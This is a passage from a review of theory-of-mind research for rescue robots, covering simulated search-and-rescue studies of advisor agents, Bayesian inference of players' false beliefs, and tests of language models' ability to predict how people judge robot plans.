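In Study 1, Huang and colleagues (2023) had 57 people search a damaged building alone in three ten-minute missions. Most were students, and all had played Minecraft. The building held 24 green victims, who each took 7.5 seconds to rescue and were worth 10 points, and 10 yellow victims, who each took 15 seconds and were worth 30. Yellow victims died after five minutes. At each door, a device beeped once if the room held only green victims and twice if it held a yellow one.

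Every player had the device. A third of them learned what its beeps meant and how the two kinds of victim differed in points and rescue time. Another third learned only how the victims differed, and the last third learned neither.

At four moments in each mission, an agent had to infer which training the player had received. Whenever a victim came into view, it also had to predict whether the player would rescue that victim next.

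Three graduate students did both tasks from video to set a standard. They had worked on the experiment for over six months and had played the game. They watched each mission once and could pause but not replay it. Huang and colleagues chose not to train them in a common method because people differ in how well they read others.

| Who predicted | Training inferred correctly | Next rescue predicted correctly |
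|---|---|---|
| Human observers (average) | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Carnegie Mellon University's agent | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| University of Arizona's agent | 80% | 96% |
| A third agent | 64% | 76% |

Random guessing would identify the training correctly a third of the time. The 96% is harder to judge, because a program that always answered "yes" would also do well if players rescued most of the victims they saw.

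The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They had exact records of events and surveys the players had filled in, while the observers had only the video. If an observer missed a victim, that counted as a wrong prediction. The groups that built the agents also reported their own results, using different methods.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the observers relied too much on what players said. During pauses, an experimenter acting as incident commander asked which kind of victim the player would save next. One player answered "yellow" and then rescued a green victim. Some players explained afterwards that a victim they passed would be hard to find again. A commander whose robot asks about her next move may similarly answer sincerely and change her mind a minute later.

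### The right action for the wrong reason

Li, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks* that many different accounts of a person's mind predict the same action. An agent can therefore predict an action correctly and still be wrong about why the person took it.

One player in Study 1 rescued only yellow victims before the five-minute mark in every mission. An observer concluded that the player had learned about the points. But the player had received neither kind of training, and may simply have known that the yellow victims would soon die.

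Both explanations predict that the player will go for yellow victims first, then switch to green ones after five minutes because by then no yellow victims are left alive. An agent with the wrong explanation could therefore predict every rescue correctly, and its mistake would not show up in the game.

Suppose someone stabilises the yellow victims in the second minute, so they are no longer about to die. A player who wants points will still walk past green victims to reach yellow ones, but a player who was trying to save the yellow victims before the deadline will go to whoever is nearest. If the agent has inferred the wrong motive, its predictions will start to fail.

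A robot could misread a commander in the same way if she keeps sending crews to the east wing first. She may think the wing is about to collapse, or that most of the residents are there. Once engineers have shored up the wing, a commander who feared a collapse will spread her crews out, while one who was thinking of the residents will keep her crews there. The robot can't tell from her past orders alone which she will do.

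Li and colleagues therefore collected explanations as well as predictions. They recorded eight players thinking aloud during missions and kept 18 recordings. Fifty people recruited online watched clips from these missions without hearing the players' thoughts. Each clip stopped just before a decision. The observer then predicted what the player would do and chose a reason from a list.

| What the observers had to judge | Correct |
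|---|---|
| Whether the player would treat a victim in view | 56.0% |
| Whether the player would enter a door in view | 31.2% |
| Which room the player would go to next | 58.2% |
| Which of three strategies the player used to choose victims | 65.5% |
| Whether the player knew what the beeps meant | 46.2% |
| Whether the player knew how victims scored | 74.0% |

Li and colleagues describe most of these results as close to guessing. But 31.2% on a yes-or-no question is much worse than guessing, so the observers probably shared some mistaken expectation about doors.

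Forgetting may explain some of the errors. One player could not remember whether there were any victims in room 207 and went back to check. The observers had seen the player search the building and had no sign that the player had forgotten. The share of spoken thoughts that might contain a false belief, such as one about which rooms the player had searched, rose from 17.0% in the first half of the missions to 34.8% in the second. The observers also made slightly worse predictions in the second half, although they had seen more of the player by then.

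Under Scheutz's rules for updating beliefs, a teammate who hears something keeps believing it until something contradicts it. A robot using these rules would assume that a commander still knew about a blocked stairwell an hour after the report, but players in the simulated missions forgot rooms within 15 minutes.

### Markers with two meanings

Study 2 tested whether agents could detect false beliefs that the experimenters had planted. In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) put 64 teams of three through two 15-minute missions each. Players chose to be searchers, who could move victims; medics, who could treat them; or engineers, who could clear rubble. Treating a regular victim earned 10 points, and a medic could do it alone. Treating a critical victim earned 50, but all three players had to gather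 before the medic could begin.

Each of the three players had a different map of the building. All three maps showed the victims and rubble in one section. Each map also showed a section that was blank on the other two, and some sections were blank on all of them.

The players carried numbered blocks to leave at doors as signals. On two players' legends, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's legend swapped the meanings, and nobody told the players that their legends might differ.

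The third player therefore misread every 1 and 2 that the others left. This player would see a 1, expect a victim and enter an empty room. It would be worse if this player left a 1 outside a room with a victim, because the others would walk past.

The set-up is a version of the Sally–Anne test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own basket. A child then has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must realise that Sally doesn't know the marble has moved.

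Six groups built agents for the study. At three points in each mission, an agent predicted the team's final score and inferred which map and which legend each player had. It also predicted whether the player with the swapped legend would enter a room after seeing a teammate's block. Human observers did the same tasks from video with sound. Freeman and colleagues scored everyone on 24 missions that the groups could not use for training.

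The human observers did better than all six agents on each of the four tasks. The observers averaged 0.47 and the agents 0.35 on Freeman and colleagues' measure of how far a score exceeded guessing. The agents were furthest behind on the two tasks that involved false beliefs, inferring the legend and predicting who would enter a room, although they got better at inferring the legend as a mission went on.

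In Study 1, most of the agents had beaten the observers. The stricter test may account for part of the reversal, since the groups could no longer score their own agents. The observers could also hear the players talk to each other, which must help in judging what somebody thinks a block means.

### Finding the player with the swapped legend

Jena (2021), in *Learning Mental Models of Experts in a Simulated Search and Rescue Scenario*, proposed agents that step in when a rescuer may be about to act on a false belief. For example, an agent that knows which player has the swapped legend could warn that player at the door.

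*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) explains how the University of Arizona's agent looked for the player with the swapped legend. The agent started by giving each player a one-in-three chance of having it, then used the victims that came into each player's view and the 1s and 2s that each player put down as evidence. It also estimated which meaning of the numbers the team had adopted, because players may follow their teammates instead of their own legend.

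Suppose a player sees a regular victim and puts down a 1. To use invented figures, say that players with the swapped legend do this 80% of the time after seeing a victim, and other players 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this player has the swapped legend is now

(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.8.

A single block has raised it from 33% to 80%. The real agent learned such rates from recorded missions.

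The agent assumes that players notice every victim on their screens and keep each one in mind for about five seconds. If a player with the normal legend sees a victim, talks to a teammate for half a minute and then puts down a 2, meaning "regular victim here", the agent assumes the player no longer has the victim in mind. It therefore reads the 2 as "no victim here" and assigns a higher probability to the player having the swapped legend. If the player always marks rooms late, more evidence strengthens this mistake, because the agent's model of how long players remember victims is wrong.

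Soares and colleagues trained and tested the agent on 52 missions and compared it with human observers on 12 more. It identified the right player significantly more often than chance and about as often as the observers did. They used only each team's first mission because the players had probably settled on a shared meaning by the second, which could make it impossible to tell who had started with which legend.

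This points to a weakness in how all these tests scored the agents. An agent got credit for inferring the legend, map or training that the experimenters had given a player, which was not always what the player believed. A player who has adopted the team's meaning no longer has a false belief and doesn't need a warning. Freeman and colleagues also report that players often ignored their maps, which may be why the agents got no better during a mission at inferring which map a player had.

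### An advisor that models teamwork

In Study 3, the agents had to help the players. Teams of three again searched a collapsed building in two 17-minute missions, with the first two minutes reserved for planning. The medic diagnosed injuries, the engineer cleared rubble but moved slowly, and the transporter moved fastest and could check rooms for victims with a sensor. The team had to stabilise each victim and carry them to the right place for their injury. Each team had one of six agents, a human advisor or no advisor. Researchers still use the data; *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), for example, compares teams simulated by language models with these human teams.

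*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent from the University of Southern California (USC). The agent estimated how well the team was working together, but did not track victims, rooms or what any player believed about them. It used measures from other research groups' software, including the team's effort, the players' anxiety and trust, and progress on shared tasks.

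The agent used a Bayesian theory of mind, which assumes that hidden mental states cause people's behaviour and uses Bayes' rule to infer those states from what people do. Here the hidden states were those of the team as a whole: its coordination and motivation, how it coped with stress and kept track of its resources, and how well its members helped each other.

To choose its advice, the agent treated the mission as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of possible states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that an action will turn one state into another. The agent can't see the true state and receives only observations that depend on it. It therefore keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each state. After taking action *a* and receiving observation *o*, it updates the belief to

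b′(s′) = k · P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

where the sum runs over the earlier states *s*, and *k* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

For a simple example with invented figures, suppose the agent is 60% sure that a team is coordinating well. Well-coordinated teams leave a request unanswered in 20% of cases and badly coordinated teams in 60%. The agent then sees an unanswered request. If the team's coordination has not changed in the meantime, the probability that it is good falls to

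(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 1/3.

The agent had seven kinds of message, and could send each of them at most once per mission:

| Message | When the agent could send it |
|---|---|
| Reminder of a time when a player was stuck in a trap | Between the two missions |
| Congratulations | A player has brought a victim to the triage area |
| Report that a player isn't responding | The player has met none of a teammate's requests, and there have been at least two |
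| Suggestion that someone help a player | The player has at least five unmet requests |
| Advice to explore more | Early in the mission |
| Advice to explore less | Late in the mission |
| Question about possible problems | The team has been mostly idle |

The agent was rewarded when the team worked together better. To get it to send any messages, Pynadath and colleagues wrote into the model that messages improve teamwork. They chose the model's links and their strengths from background knowledge and, as they admit, a good deal of guesswork. They also supplied the response probabilities, P(r | a) in the stairwell example, so the agent predicted that its advice would help because they had assumed it would.

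### What happened after the advice

The thirteen teams that worked with the USC agent had the worst mission scores of any group and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. However, they scored best on collective effort, ahead of even the teams with a human advisor. Pynadath and colleagues note that these teams were generally less skilled at the game beforehand and that their agent sent the fewest messages. Even the human advisor did not significantly improve scores in Study 3.

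To see whether players followed the advice, the researchers compared behaviour before and after each message. In every mission, players completed activities more often after the congratulations. In 12 of 18 missions, unanswered requests became less frequent after the report of an unresponsive player. Pynadath and colleagues count this as a success, but if increases and decreases were equally likely, chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 12% of the time. The agent also sent the report when the problem was unusually bad, so the problem might have eased without it.

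The suggestion to help a player with unmet requests seems to have failed, since the problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions. But requests pile up during a mission, so a player is more likely to have five unmet ones near the end, whatever the advisor does. How often this happened had almost no relation to the final score, according to Pynadath and colleagues, so the players may have been right to ignore the suggestion.

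*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) compared all the advisors using 222 missions by 111 teams. The researchers' software sorted the missions into eight groups by what the players talked about. The researchers ranked the groups by average score, which ranged from 421 to 635, and then checked whether a team's conversation moved towards a better or worse group after each message.

| Advisor | Missions | Missions in the top three groups | Moved up after a message | Moved down | Difference |
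|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC | 28 | 9 | 32.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Human | 26 | 9 | 30.7% | 25.2% | +5.5 |
| University of Arizona | 28 | 11 | 29.4% | 28.0% | +1.4 |
| Charles River Analytics | 28 | 15 | 32.1% | 32.5% | −0.4 |
| DOLL and MIT | 28 | 12 | 29.1% | 30.8% | −1.7 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 28 | 13 | 22.6% | 24.4% | −1.8 |
| SIFT | 28 | 12 | 33.1% | 35.0% | −1.9 |
| None | 28 | 16 | – | – | – |

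Jalal-Kamali and colleagues report −1.4 for Arizona, but their percentages give +1.4. For every agent except USC's, the moves up and down nearly cancelled out. USC's result comes from 80 messages, with 26 moves up and 16 down, a difference that chance could easily produce. Gurney and Pynadath worked on both the USC agent and this comparison.

Teams without an advisor had the most missions in the top groups. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams happened to be without an advisor and weaker ones with USC's agent. But the groups reflect how teams talked during the missions, when the advisors were already sending messages, so bad advice could have produced the same pattern. Pynadath and colleagues measured lower game skill beforehand in the teams with USC's agent, which supports the explanation that those teams were weaker. Their lower skill would also have left them more room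 to move up.

### Which messages went with better scores

The agents differed in what they talked about as well as how often. Bendell, Williams and colleagues counted 2,067 messages from the agents (*Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, 2023). Williams, Bendell and colleagues sorted the messages by content and compared them with results from each team's second mission (*The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, 2023). Their *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (2023) covered more kinds of message.

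| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Example | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 30.2% | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." | −0.241 |
| What a player seems to think or need | 14.5% | "Blue, it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim." | −0.286 |
| Mission status | 6.5% | "There are 3 minutes left." | 0.252 |
| Useful information | 3.2% | A victim nearby is ready to move | 0.322 |

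The messages that most openly displayed a theory of mind were associated with lower scores and fewer rescues of critical victims. Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages interfered with the players' understanding of each other or repeated what they already knew.

Another explanation is that an agent tells Blue he seems to need help when he is already struggling, and teams with struggling players score badly with or without the message. The figure of −0.286 is also based on the number of these messages. As a share of all the messages a team received, they had almost no relation to the score (−0.076). The study shows that struggling teams still scored badly after receiving these messages, but not that the messages did harm.

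The same goes for the reminders about marker blocks. Bendell and colleagues found that teams with the USC agent placed fewer blocks when reminders made up more of its messages. The reminders might have annoyed the teams, or the agent might have sent more of them to teams that were forgetting their blocks. For another agent, messages about what players seemed to think were associated with more blocks. Each of these results comes from only about 14 teams, and Bendell and colleagues warn that they ran so many comparisons that some of the results could be false positives.

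### Wrong about the player, or right at the wrong moment

An agent that models a player's beliefs accurately can still send useless messages. In one mission, an agent sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times. A limit on repeats, which the USC agent had, would have fixed this, but a better model of the players' beliefs would not.

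Other messages came too late. One told a player, "You just missed marking that last room. There was a critical victim there." The agent was right, but the player had already left the room. If it had predicted the omission while the player was still at the door, the player would not have had to walk back.

The wording and recipient of a message also matter. Blue learns little from being told that he seems to need help. Another message advised a player to work more closely with the medic, "who appears to be prioritizing next victim regardless of severity". Williams and colleagues think this kind of message is more useful because it describes what a teammate is doing and suggests a remedy. A robot might likewise help the commander more by telling her what a crew wrongly believes than by telling her what she seems to be thinking.

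Making a warning politer or better timed doesn't help if the agent's inference is wrong. If the Arizona agent wrongly inferred that a player had the swapped legend because the player marked rooms late, it would warn the wrong person. Correlations between messages and scores don't separate such errors from problems with wording or timing. To separate them, researchers would have to record what the agent inferred before each message, check whether it was true at that moment, and then look at what the player did.

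The two kinds of message associated with better scores also need the least theory of mind. For example, an agent can report that three minutes are left without knowing what the players believe. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the programme's tests more broadly, on the grounds that the agents could handle the interactions without theory of mind, and perhaps handle them best that way. It argues that a proper test needs a task so complex, and information so unevenly divided, that an agent can't do well without modelling minds. The swapped legends in Study 2 came closer to meeting this standard than the advice in Study 3.

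Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that worked on the programme, told ASU News that the agents' ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited".

### Which teams liked their advisor

Study 4 used bomb disposal instead of rescue, but it has the most data on how people viewed their advisors. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) covers 1,095 missions by teams drawn from 276 people. Each team had one of two agents, and players could reply by choosing from a list of answers.

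Before the missions, the players took tests of task ability, such as sense of direction and experience with games, and of teamwork ability, such as reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Teams strong in either rated their advisor as more helpful and trustworthy than teams weak in both did, and teams strong in both gave the best ratings.

The strong teams' higher scores did not explain why they rated the advisor better, because score had no significant effect on advisor ratings. It did affect how players rated their own team. The study found no clear sign that teams performed better with advisors than they would have without them.

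These differences were small. Each kind of ability accounted for about 4 to 6% of the variation in ratings. The same people played in many of the teams, so the 1,095 missions provide less evidence than 1,095 independent missions would.

If commanders resemble these players, a robot can't tell from their approval whether its advice works. A capable commander might rate the robot highly even when it has made no difference to the rescue, and models of trust would have to account for this.

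The agents also had no memory of earlier missions, so they had to treat every player as new each time, even one person who took part in 131 missions.

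## Using a language model to stand in for the commander

For the simulated missions, researchers wrote the advisors' models of the players by hand or trained them on recordings of the same game. A robot working with an unfamiliar commander at a collapsed building has no such recordings. It could instead use a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations and answers. Much of that text describes what people expect, notice and misunderstand.

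Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) examined this proposal in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*. The robot describes the situation, its plan and what the observer knows, then asks the language model whether the observer would find the plan explicable, meaning in line with what he or she expects. If not, the robot can change the plan before anyone sees it. The language model would replace Ĥ, the robot's estimate of the commander's model, which somebody had to supply in the planning systems described earlier. It would need a second-order model, because it has to judge what a human would think of the robot.

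### Twenty plans and a hundred people

The researchers tested two models from 2023, GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5, both long since superseded. They wrote 20 situations, four for each of five settings, including urban search and rescue. In each setting, they asked one question about explicability and three about whether the robot's first steps revealed its goal (legibility), revealed the rest of its route (predictability) or hid its goal (obfuscation).

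In one rescue situation, a robot has to hand a medical kit to a commander who can only handle light ones. A heavy kit lies near her and a light one across the hallway. The observer sees the layout from above but doesn't know what the kits weigh. The robot fetches the light kit. According to the researchers, the observer should find this odd, because the other kit was closer.

To check the questions and set a standard, they put them to 100 people recruited online, 20 for each setting. These are the shares who gave the expected answer:

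| Property of the plan | Search and rescue | Average of all five settings |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 35% | 44% |
| Legible | 85% | 80% |
| Predictable | 75% | 83% |
| Obfuscatory | 80% | 75% |

Across the four properties, people gave the expected answer 69% to 74% of the time in each setting, and GPT-4 came close. But on explicability, the property the robot most needs to predict, people gave the expected answer slightly less than half the time. In the medical kit situation, 13 of 20 found the plan sensible, perhaps because they couldn't set aside the weights they had just read. Another question reused the supposedly puzzling example of the Fetch robot tucking its arm before it moves, but 70% of participants saw nothing odd in it.

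A robot needs to know what its commander will think, so a language model is a poor stand-in if it rates a plan as odd when most people find it sensible. In the medical kit situation, GPT-4's answer was that the plan was inexplicable because the robot had passed over the closer kit. This matched the researchers' judgment but not that of most participants.

Verma and colleagues also found that the distribution of GPT-4's answers was closer to people's than to the expected answers. This comparison covers only the overall mix of answers, so GPT-4's mix could have been close to people's even if it disagreed with them about individual plans.

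### An observer who cannot see the robot

In one later test, the researchers added a sentence to the prompts saying that the human observer could not see the robot acting, and offered "can't say" as a third answer. That was the right answer in all 20 situations, but GPT-4 gave it in only one. Random guessing would have given it in six or seven. This would be a serious failure in a rescue robot, because a commander outside a building usually can't see the robot.

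The wording may explain some of the errors. The prompt still described the robot's steps, then included an instruction to imagine being the observer and judge "such a partial plan". A reader could take this as a hypothetical question about those steps. "No" is also a defensible answer to the legibility questions, since an observer who sees nothing can't identify the goal.

The researchers tested this change on people in only one situation. Twenty new participants watched a video of Fetch picking up a block and stepping to the left, with the robot blurred. Of these, 75% chose "can't say" and 25% chose "no". The comparison with GPT-4's one in 20 is uneven because the participants could see the blurring, while GPT-4 had to infer its effects from a sentence.

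The researchers made a closer comparison by giving frames from the blurred video to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They did this four times, sampling the frames at different intervals. Three times it answered that it could not clearly see the robot acting and that the robot's plan was legible. Ambiguous wording is a less convincing explanation for this, since none of the human viewers gave that combination of answers.

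### An irrelevant label and a repeated question

Another test added information that should have made no difference. The robot wore a label reading "Not a Legible Agent", and the prompt included contradictory statements about whether the observer had seen it. The researchers intended these statements to cancel each other out, but GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four properties. In the video version, the label was too small to read, and 85% of people called the plan legible, compared with 90% without the label. The written and video versions also differ because an unreadable label is easier to ignore than a contradiction in a prompt.

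The last test asked GPT-4 the same question ten times, and it switched between "yes" and "no". The result that the researchers emphasise comes from a temperature of 2, the highest setting. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses among possible answers. If it would answer "yes" with probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature τ the probability is

p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)).

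A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so only 67% of the time at a temperature of 2. At the higher temperature, the chance that it gives ten identical answers is less than 2%, even though it clearly favours "yes". At a temperature of 0, it would always answer "yes". A robot's designer would normally choose a low temperature, so this test exaggerates the problem.

A robot may need the probability of each response rather than one firm answer. The sum in the stairwell example uses this probability, P(r | a), and some commanders would object to a plan that others accept. How often a language model answers "yes" depends on its training and temperature, so the designer would have to check that frequency against the responses of real commanders before using it as a probability.

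### No theory of mind, or an unreliable one?

Verma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's theory of mind is an illusion. They argue that irrelevant details would not sway anyone who really reasons about other minds, and note that earlier work treated a single such error as disqualifying. Some of the people in the video test would also have failed by that standard.

Knowing whether the errors are random or systematic is more useful to a robot's designer. The designer can reduce random errors by asking the model the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If each answer has a two-thirds chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of nine answers is right about 86% of the time. But a model that doesn't account for the fact that the commander can't see the robot will keep making the same mistake. The changing answers to repeated questions are random errors.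 The 19 wrong answers out of 20 look systematic, whether GPT-4 could not use the information or misread the question.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a good test. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop held that January, reports that the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and stressed that an ability should carry over from one context to another. By that standard, 20 short descriptions are too few to establish or rule out a theory of mind.

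### What newer models can do

Nobody appears to have repeated the 20 situations with a newer model, but *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) still cites the old result as showing that language models are not reliable at theory of mind. Its review of eight studies also found none that had checked whether the explanations people received matched the robot's internal reasoning.

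*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) is the closest newer work on changed wording. The researchers tested reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The tests included the Sally–Anne story, stories involving sarcasm and double bluffs, and new versions of the small changes that had made GPT-3 fail. They wrote new versions because the published ones could have been in the models' training data.

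Reasoning models handled the changes better. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, but probably haven't learned a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds. They cite research on mathematics and programming, which found that training models to reason mainly helps them reach answers they could already produce some of the time. If the same is true of reasoning about beliefs, the older models' ability is better described as unreliable than absent. But the tests used stories about people, and doing well on them doesn't establish that a model can predict how a fire officer will view a robot's detour.

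Answering questions about beliefs is also easier than acting to change them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 40 people on 600 tasks in which they had to make characters believe certain things without talking to them. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that a marble is in the basket, a model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it. A rescue robot does something similar, but without deceiving anyone, when it opens a door in view of the commander to show her that the door is unlocked.

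GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the people, who had first passed two simple tasks. All the models, like the people, succeeded less often at creating false beliefs than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of those with a true one. GPT-5's performance also varied more than people's when the same task moved between settings such as a hotel, a hospital and a military base, and a robot would have to work in more unusual settings than these.

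The characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks saw everything that happened in their room, and a program worked out their beliefs from fixed rules. The players in the simulated rescues forgot rooms and ignored their maps, so predicting them would have been harder. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), a Nao humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its own conversations with four people. The paper concludes that a language model's self-assessment alone is probably not enough.

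### Working out what a person has seen

A robot can also infer a person's beliefs from what it sees them do, and use a language model for a smaller part of the task. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates where a person thinks objects are.

The robot keeps two maps of object locations, one for its own beliefs and one for the person's. Both maps start out the same. The robot updates its own map using a depth camera. When it sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders. It then checks which objects on its own map are in their field of view and not blocked by a wall, and copies those locations to the person's map. If the person has been out of sight, the robot assumes they took a short route from where it last saw them to where it sees them now, and adds what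 they would have seen along the way.

The researchers tested this in a household simulator. A simulated person comes home after most objects have moved, and walks through the rooms for about a minute with the robot following. The error is the average distance between where the robot thinks the person believes an object to be and where they actually believe it to be:

Error = (1/N) · Σ minCost(A_c, B_c).

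Here N is the number of objects, A_c and B_c are the two sets of locations for objects of class *c* (such as spoons), and minCost is the smallest total distance needed to match one set to the other. The sum runs over all classes.

The average error was 0.36 metres. Much of this may come from the simulator, since errors reached 0.25 metres even when nothing in the house had moved. An average can also hide a serious mistake. If the robot is exactly right about 19 objects but wrong by seven metres about the only stretcher, its average error is 0.35 metres.

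The simulated person noticed every object in view and updated their beliefs the same way the robot did, so the test measured how well the robot could track what the person had a chance to see. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this and say no suitable data exist on what people notice in a home or workplace. They also ran the system on a real robot but give no accuracy figures for it.

Leaving out the guessed routes did not change the error, presumably because the robot stayed close behind the person. A robot working for a commander outside the building would rarely or never see her, so it would have to infer what she knew from the messages she received and the video on her screen, which this system does not do.

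The researchers used the language model to identify which of the person's false beliefs mattered for an activity such as cooking, a question Scheutz had left open. When the model saw the whole list of objects at once, 56% of the objects it chose were relevant, and it found 86% of all the relevant ones. When it considered each object separately and reasoned step by step, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. The researchers prefer the second method because they expect people to prefer fewer recommendations to wrong ones. In a damaged building, however, missing more than half of the relevant facts could do more harm than a few unnecessary messages.

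### Waiting for the right moment to help

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot could tell when to correct a false belief. In one simulated home, David thinks an apple is still in its old place. The robot should do nothing while he is busy with something else, but should fetch the apple from the refrigerator once he has looked for it and can't find it.

MindClaw keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. After each observation, it chooses whether to update the table, reason about the person, act or do nothing. Its developers compared it with models that received the robot's observations and had to decide directly what to do.

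| System | Stepped in on time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

The high scores for silence mean little by themselves, because a robot that never acts gets 100%, as one of the other models tested did. The direct models also had to produce commands that the simulator could carry out, so a model could fail a task even if it judged the person's belief correctly.

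Removing the belief table reduced MindClaw's task completion from 14.4% to zero. The average of its scores for stepping in and staying silent fell from 67.8% to 61.4%. Since the score for silence can't exceed 100%, MindClaw must still have stepped in on time in at least 22.8% of the cases where someone needed help, but it evidently didn't give the right help. This is good evidence that the table is useful in this system, although the researchers designed the rest of the system around it and many of the tasks involved false beliefs.

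Even with the table, MindClaw failed to complete about six out of seven tasks. Its rule for stepping in would also need to change for a rescue. MindClaw waits until a false belief stops someone from finding an apple, which avoids needless interruptions, but a commander who believes a blocked stairwell is open needs to be told before the crew reaches the rubble.

Both systems have been evaluated only on household tasks, and neither had to model a person who directs others. The consequences of a false belief at home usually fall on the person who holds it, but a rescue commander's false belief can send somebody else into danger.

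### A search and rescue platform from Lund

*Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation platform for search and rescue, developed mainly at Lund University in Sweden. An operator controls a ground vehicle and can use a drone. The platform records the operator's commands and choice of camera, and the movements of both machines.

The researchers use a framework that sorts an operator's activity into six levels. The lowest level is physical actions such as braking. The next four are the use of controls and information, general plans such as a search pattern, trade-offs such as speed against safety, and goals such as reaching a survivor. The highest level is the operator's understanding of the whole situation.

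In the example mission, an operator sees a survivor on the vehicle's video and marks the location. The operator approaches slowly, checks for other casualties with heat sensors, then speeds up and comes to some debris. The operator backs away, decides to save time by not using the drone, inspects the debris on camera and steers around it.

The researchers show that they can divide this mission into moments of perception, decision and action, and assign each to a level. They report no experiment with participants and no figures for how accurately the software infers an operator's intent. In the introduction they list real-time intent inference among the platform's capabilities, but in the conclusion they describe a Bayesian method for it as future work. Help from a drone that infers the operator's intent is also a proposal.

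The inference will be difficult because a log can record that the operator did not use the drone, but not why. The operator might have wanted to save time, forgotten about the drone, or not trusted it. An offer to scout the debris would help someone who had forgotten, but could annoy someone in a hurry. To test its inferences, the project will need to find out what operators were thinking, for instance by asking them to think aloud, as researchers did with players in the simulated rescues.

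### Should robots infer mental states at all?

In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that robotics relies too heavily on ascribing hidden mental states. He rejects three assumptions behind this approach: that behaviour gets its meaning from a hidden state that caused it, that understanding someone requires inferring that state, and that a passive observer has enough information to infer it.

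In his view, people establish what an action means by responding to each other. Whether a raised hand becomes a greeting, for example, depends partly on what the other person does next. He therefore thinks a robot should use its actions to test a tentative interpretation, and correct itself if the response isn't what it expected. Designers should work on robots that can keep an interaction going and repair misunderstandings, and spend less effort on models of hidden states. As evidence that this can work, he cites self-driving cars that learn about other drivers by interacting with them, and language models that suggest plausible actions without explicitly inferring mental states.

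The "take a right" conversation supports part of his argument, because it took the searcher's question to clear up a misunderstanding that neither person had noticed at first.

Jung's approach would suit a robot that has heard tapping in a side corridor. It could turn towards the sound, tell the commander why and wait a few seconds. If she objects, it has lost little time and learned something about her priorities.

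But a probe works only if the commander can respond before any harm occurs. If a robot doesn't report a blocked stairwell because it thinks she already knows about it, she has nothing to respond to. The robot may not find out it was wrong until her next order, and by then a crew may be on its way. So the robot has to estimate what she believes before it decides to stay silent.

The robot may also need a model of the commander's beliefs to interpret her response. If it announces a detour and gets no reply, she may have agreed, missed the message or lost the radio link. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) makes a related point about robots that try to reveal their goals through their movements. Such a robot needs a second-order model because it has to judge its plan from the viewpoint of an observer whose idea of the robot may be wrong.

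Jung accepts that theory of mind has led to major advances. His objection is strongest against a robot that infers a belief once and then acts as if it were certain. A robot could instead keep an uncertain estimate of what its commander believes, ask a question when the answer would change its plan, and revise the estimate when she replies. Researchers could test how much the estimate adds by running the same rescue missions with and without it, using robots that are equally good at asking questions, and cutting the radio link in some missions.

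## Predicting whether people will follow the robot's advice

When a robot reports that the east stairwell is blocked, the commander may redirect the crew, ask for a second look or ignore the message. If the robot can predict her response, it can choose whether to send the message alone, add a photograph or ask a firefighter to confirm.

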